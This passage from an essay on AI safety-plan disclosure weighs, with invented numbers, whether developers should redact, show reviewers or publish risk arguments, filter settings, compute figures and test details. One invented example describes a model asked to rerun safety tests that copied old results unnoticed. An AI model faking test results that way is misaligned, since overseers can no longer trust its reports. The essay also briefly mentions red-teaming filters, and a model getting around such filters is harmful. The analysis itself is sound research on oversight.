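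The cases therefore show how secrecy can go wrong, but they are poor evidence of how often it does. Estimating the frequency requires choosing plans before knowing how they turned out. METR has come closest to this with the five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports it has published since October 2025. METR did not undertake any of them because of a disaster. In each review, it agreed that the risk was low or very low but found important weaknesses in the argument. That suggests a typical withheld passage is more likely to weaken a developer's case than to overturn it. But all five reviews concerned one company that volunteered, and the models were still limited enough that a weak argument could reach the right conclusion.

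A regulator could collect better evidence by randomly sampling withheld passages from every large developer's plans and giving them to reviewers who had already written down their opinion of the public version. The share of passages that changed a reviewer's mind would be a fair estimate of how much secrecy harms outside review. Reviewers could use the same sample to estimate part of the benefit of secrecy by asking what a capable attacker could have done with each passage.

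## A worked decision with numbers

Nobody has yet collected evidence like that, so a developer has to rely on estimates. If it writes them down as numbers, other people can at least argue about them one at a time. The developer in the example below is invented, and so are all its numbers. Somebody at the company wants to withhold each of five passages in its safety plan:

- **Risk argument:** twelve pages that lead from test results and safeguards to the conclusion that the risk is low.
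- **Biological test details:** the prompts and laboratory steps from a test of whether the model could help someone grow a dangerous virus.
- **Safeguard settings:** how suspicious a request must look before a filter blocks it, and which kinds of request the filter skips.
- **Training-compute figures:** how much computation went into each model.
- **An embarrassing test failure:** staff asked a model to rerun some safety tests, it copied the previous month's results, and nobody noticed for nine days.

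### The rule

For each passage and access level, the developer estimates two amounts:

> Value of review = chance of a flaw × chance this reader finds it × chance the developer then fixes it × loss avoided
>
> Harm of disclosure = chance the text reaches a misuser × chance it enables harm × size of the harm

It then chooses the level at which value exceeds harm by the most. This puts numbers on the advice in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) that biologists should disclose information in whatever way most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones. Shevlane and Dafoe likewise recommend comparing every available form of disclosure, since the choice is rarely between only publishing and not publishing.

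Both amounts must be in the same unit, so 100 points here is the damage from one successful attack of the kind the filter should stop. The chance of enabling harm covers only harm the misuser could not have done without the text. With no outside reader, both amounts are zero. A thief could steal the plan from the developer's own computers whatever access level outside readers have, so that risk does not affect the comparison.

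### The safeguard settings

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the settings have a serious flaw, which would do 100 points of harm if left unfixed. If somebody pointed the flaw out, there is an 80% chance that the developer would fix it. Readers of a redacted public text have a 10% chance of finding the flaw, a confidential reviewer has a 40% chance, and the readers of a full publication together have a 60% chance.

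A misuser has a 1% chance of working out the settings from the redacted text and a 2% chance of getting them through a leak from the reviewer. If the full text is published, a misuser is certain to get the settings. Once a misuser has them, the settings have a 20% chance of enabling 100 points of harm.

| Access level | Value of review | Harm of disclosure | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside reader | 0 | 0 | 0 |
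| Redacted public text | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 100 = 1.6 | 0.01 × 0.2 × 100 = 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Confidential reviewer | 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 100 = 6.4 | 0.02 × 0.2 × 100 = 0.4 | 6.0 |
| Full publication | 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 100 = 9.6 | 1 × 0.2 × 100 = 20 | −10.4 |

The confidential reviewer is easily the best single option. Full publication would catch more flaws, but it would add only 3.2 points of value and 19.6 points of harm. The developer can also combine two levels by publishing the redacted text and showing the full settings to the reviewer. If the two sets of readers find flaws independently and the two kinds of leak are independent, the net value rises to about 6.8.

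### How wrong the guesses can be

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who used to run the White House office that reviews federal regulations, recommends break-even analysis when officials can't put a number on something important. *The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein, 2014) gives the example of a US rule requiring rear-view cameras in new vehicles. The Department of Transportation expected the rule to cost $546 million to $620 million, but the benefits it could put a dollar value on came to only $265 million to $396 million. It went ahead because of benefits it could not value in dollars, such as sparing parents the anguish of having run over their own child. Break-even analysis means working out how large those benefits would have to be to justify the rule. On most reasonable assumptions, they would have to be worth at least $200 million.

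The developer can do the same with the chance that the settings enable harm, which is probably its weakest guess. If that chance is *e*, full publication has a net value of 9.6 − 100*e* and the confidential reviewer has 6.4 − 2*e*. These are equal when 98*e* = 3.2, so full publication is better only if *e* is below about 3.3%. The security team then only has to judge whether the chance is above or below that threshold, not whether it is 15% or 25%.

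The developer could test this by giving the settings to skilled people and seeing whether any of them got a dangerous answer past the filter. But about 90 people would have to try, and all fail, before the developer could be 95% confident that the chance was below 3.3%.

The chance of a leak matters much less. If that chance is *r*, the confidential reviewer has a net value of 6.4 − 20*r*, which falls to the redacted text's 1.4 when *r* is 25%. A developer that fears leaks and publishes a redacted text instead of showing a reviewer the settings is acting as if the reviewer had more than a 25% chance of leaking them. At the assumed leak rate, even a reviewer with just over about an 11% chance of finding the flaw does better than the redacted text.

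Even if public readers found every flaw, full publication would bring 16 points of benefit and 20 points of harm. Supporters of openness might say that 60% is too low an estimate of the share of flaws these readers would find. According to *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), the security community overwhelmingly favours work on tools that attackers could also use, partly because people have to study a harm to learn how to reduce it.

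A better argument for publishing the settings is that attackers would discover them anyway. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), which models how developers should release AI systems that attackers could misuse, considers the case where AI makes finding flaws almost effortless, so attackers find them whether or not anyone discloses them. If the 20% figure assumes that no misuser would discover the settings alone, full publication becomes the best choice once more than about 84% of misusers would do so.

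### All five passages

The other passages need different estimates of flaws and harm, but the developer can keep the comparison simple by using the same chances of detection and leaks. A useful fourth option is to have reviewers read the text on site without taking copies. Suppose this gives a reviewer a 30% chance of finding a flaw and gives someone who would misuse the text a 0.2% chance of getting it.

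In the table, the second column is the chance of a flaw × the chance of a fix × the loss avoided. The third column is the chance of enabling harm × the size of the harm. Each net value is the second column × the chance of detection, minus the third column × the chance that the text reaches someone who would misuse it.

| Passage | Value if a reader finds any flaw | Harm if a misuser reads it | Redacted text | On-site reading | Confidential reviewer | Full publication | Choice |
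|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk argument | 0.3 × 0.8 × 100 = 24 | 0.01 × 100 = 1 | 2.4 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 13.4 | Full publication |
| Biological test details | 0.1 × 0.8 × 100 = 8 | 0.3 × 1,000 = 300 | −2.2 | 1.8 | −2.8 | −295.2 | On-site reading |
| Safeguard settings | 0.2 × 0.8 × 100 = 16 | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 6.0 | −10.4 | Confidential reviewer |
| Training-compute figures | 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10 | 0.02 × 50 = 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | Full publication |
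| Embarrassing test failure | 0.5 × 0.8 × 25 = 10 | 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.9 | Full publication |

Sharing the risk argument could do some harm. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) notes that a malicious actor who saw an estimate of how a model could be misused might have more reason to seek unauthorised access to the model. But the argument mostly consists of reasoning that critics can improve. Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested that a risk model's structure may often be more useful to share than its exact parameters, which may also be more sensitive.

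Even a redacted text of the biological details scores below zero, because the possible harm is so large that a small chance of a reader working out a missing step outweighs the benefit. The public version should therefore give the test's result but not its method. If the possible harm were more than 4,000 points instead of 1,000, on-site reading would also score below zero, and the developer should show the details to nobody outside unless it could find a safer way.

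*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) compares this division to drug companies' practice of publishing trial protocols and records of side effects but not synthesis methods. The failed test resembles a side effect, since other developers can learn from it and an attacker gains almost nothing. The company may still fear a lawsuit, and participants at the workshop on risk modelling warned that, without legal protection, organisations may have strong reasons to suppress such information.

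### Where the company and the public disagree

The table includes gains and losses to everybody. A company deciding for itself would count some of them differently, such as those for the training-compute figures. For these figures, a flaw would be a mistaken claim about how fast the models are improving, and a misuser would be a rival that used the figures to build more dangerous models sooner.

Suppose the company would bear only 30% of the losses in the table, because most victims of a catastrophe would have no connection to it. Suppose also that it would lose 4 points of business if rivals read the figures. Those 4 points aren't counted as a loss to the public, because most of the business would go to another company.

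| Access level | Public's account | Company's account |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted public text | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Confidential reviewer | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| Full publication | 5.0 | −2.5 |

A confidential reviewer scores higher than a redacted text in both accounts, so a company that keeps the figures from every reviewer can't explain this by its commercial interests alone. Moving from the reviewer to full publication, however, would give the public about 1 more point and the company about 3.6 fewer. Peter Swire described a similar conflict in 2006, according to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*. Organisations decide what to disclose partly for security and partly to beat competitors, so they may disclose much more or less than would be best for society.

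The company would choose publication only if the lost business were worth less than about 0.3 points, which could happen once rivals had overtaken the models. The public would also do better with a confidential reviewer if the chance that the figures would help a rival build something dangerous were above about 4%, rather than the assumed 2%. The company may sincerely believe the chance is that high, so it should have someone without a financial interest make the estimate.

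OpenAI faced a similar choice in November 2026, when it published the pretraining loss of 13 models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent. Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) reported in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape was an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admitted that it had used only a small amount of test data.

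Publication also led a rival to publish its own figures. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to do so, and on 4 December its chief science officer did, saying in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that he was "responding in kind". In the invented company's account, rivals only take business away. If rivals might also publish figures in return, the company would get something back for its disclosure, and the public would get two sets of figures.

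Compute figures could benefit the public more than the table assumes, because governments might need them to check that companies had slowed down. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies publish how they divide their computing power. In their example, research on new capabilities uses 66% of that power without a slowdown and 20% with one. They think a determined company could cheat a basic version of the scheme, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

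Even a rough figure can change outsiders' views. In December Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released that year were trained with no more than 10^26 operations. The next day backslashN (2026) wrote on the forum LessWrong, in *backslashN's Shortform*, that this seemed like bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Another commenter replied that the most capable models could still have used more.

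Secrecy may protect less than the company thinks. The research group Epoch AI already estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers use (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*). Anthropic published a breakdown of its computing use in September, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says outside evaluators will monitor such figures. Rivals would still learn more from the exact amount of computing used for each model than from a company-wide total.

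### What the rule leaves out

People take more care when they expect someone to check their work, so a review can help even before the reviewer reads anything. Suppose the prospect of a confidential review cuts the chance of a flaw in the safeguard settings from 20% to 15%. The expected loss is 20 points with no review, and it falls to 10.2 when the writers take more care and the reviewer checks their work. The review is therefore worth 9.8 points, compared with 6.4 if the writers took no extra care. A developer that ignores this deterrent effect will show its plans to too few people.

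The rule also leaves out public trust. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out several options for what evaluators could publish. Keeping even the existence of a review secret carries the least risk of a leak, but outsiders then can't tell whether the developer dealt with what the evaluators found. A published summary could come with a developer response naming who will make each change and by when. That would probably also raise the chance of a fix, which the table holds constant.

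Passages held by the same reviewer tend to leak together, since a thief who steals the reviewer's laptop gets every passage on it. This doesn't change the expected total if the harms simply add up, but some passages are far more dangerous in combination. Suppose a misuser with both the biological details and the safeguard settings could do an extra 200 points of expected harm. If one reviewer held both, a 2% chance of a leak would add 4 points. If two reviewers each held one, and each had an independent 2% chance of a leak, the combination would add only 0.08 points. The developer should therefore give the two passages to different people who don't share a computer system.

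Harm can also build up across many documents. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* deliberately omits citations from one paragraph, because each link to dangerous public material makes that material slightly easier to find. A developer that scores one passage at a time would rate such a link as almost harmless.

The numbers may be little more than guesses. *The Oracle's Gambit* calls the translation of test scores into quantitative risk an open problem, and some researchers rely on expert judgement to do it, though experts may not be good at this. METR (2026) doubted Anthropic's employee survey partly because METR's earlier research had found it hard to get calibrated answers to similar questions. Answers are calibrated if events that people call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. The 20% chance that the safeguard settings enable harm could easily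 be an average of three people's hunches, even though it looks like a measurement in a column of decimals.

False precision also makes the rule easy to manipulate. A manager who wants to keep the settings from the public only has to enter 4% instead of 3%. The developer should record who made each estimate and why, and ask the reviewer for a separate estimate before either sees the other's. Both should give ranges. If they agree that the chance is somewhere between 5% and 50%, the confidential reviewer is the better choice at both ends, so they don't need to agree on an exact figure. Swire's original model of disclosure avoided the problem by using "high" and "low" instead of numbers, according to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004).

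Sometimes nobody can give even a range. Sunstein's *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* discusses the distinction that the economists John Maynard Keynes and Frank Knight drew in 1921 between risks with known odds and outcomes to which people can't assign a probability. A break-even figure doesn't settle the choice if nobody can say whether the chance of harm is above or below it, but the developer can still compare how much each wrong choice would lose. If the safeguard settings could never enable harm, choosing the confidential reviewer over publication would lose 3.2 points. If they had a 40% chance of enabling it, choosing publication over the reviewer would lose 36 points.
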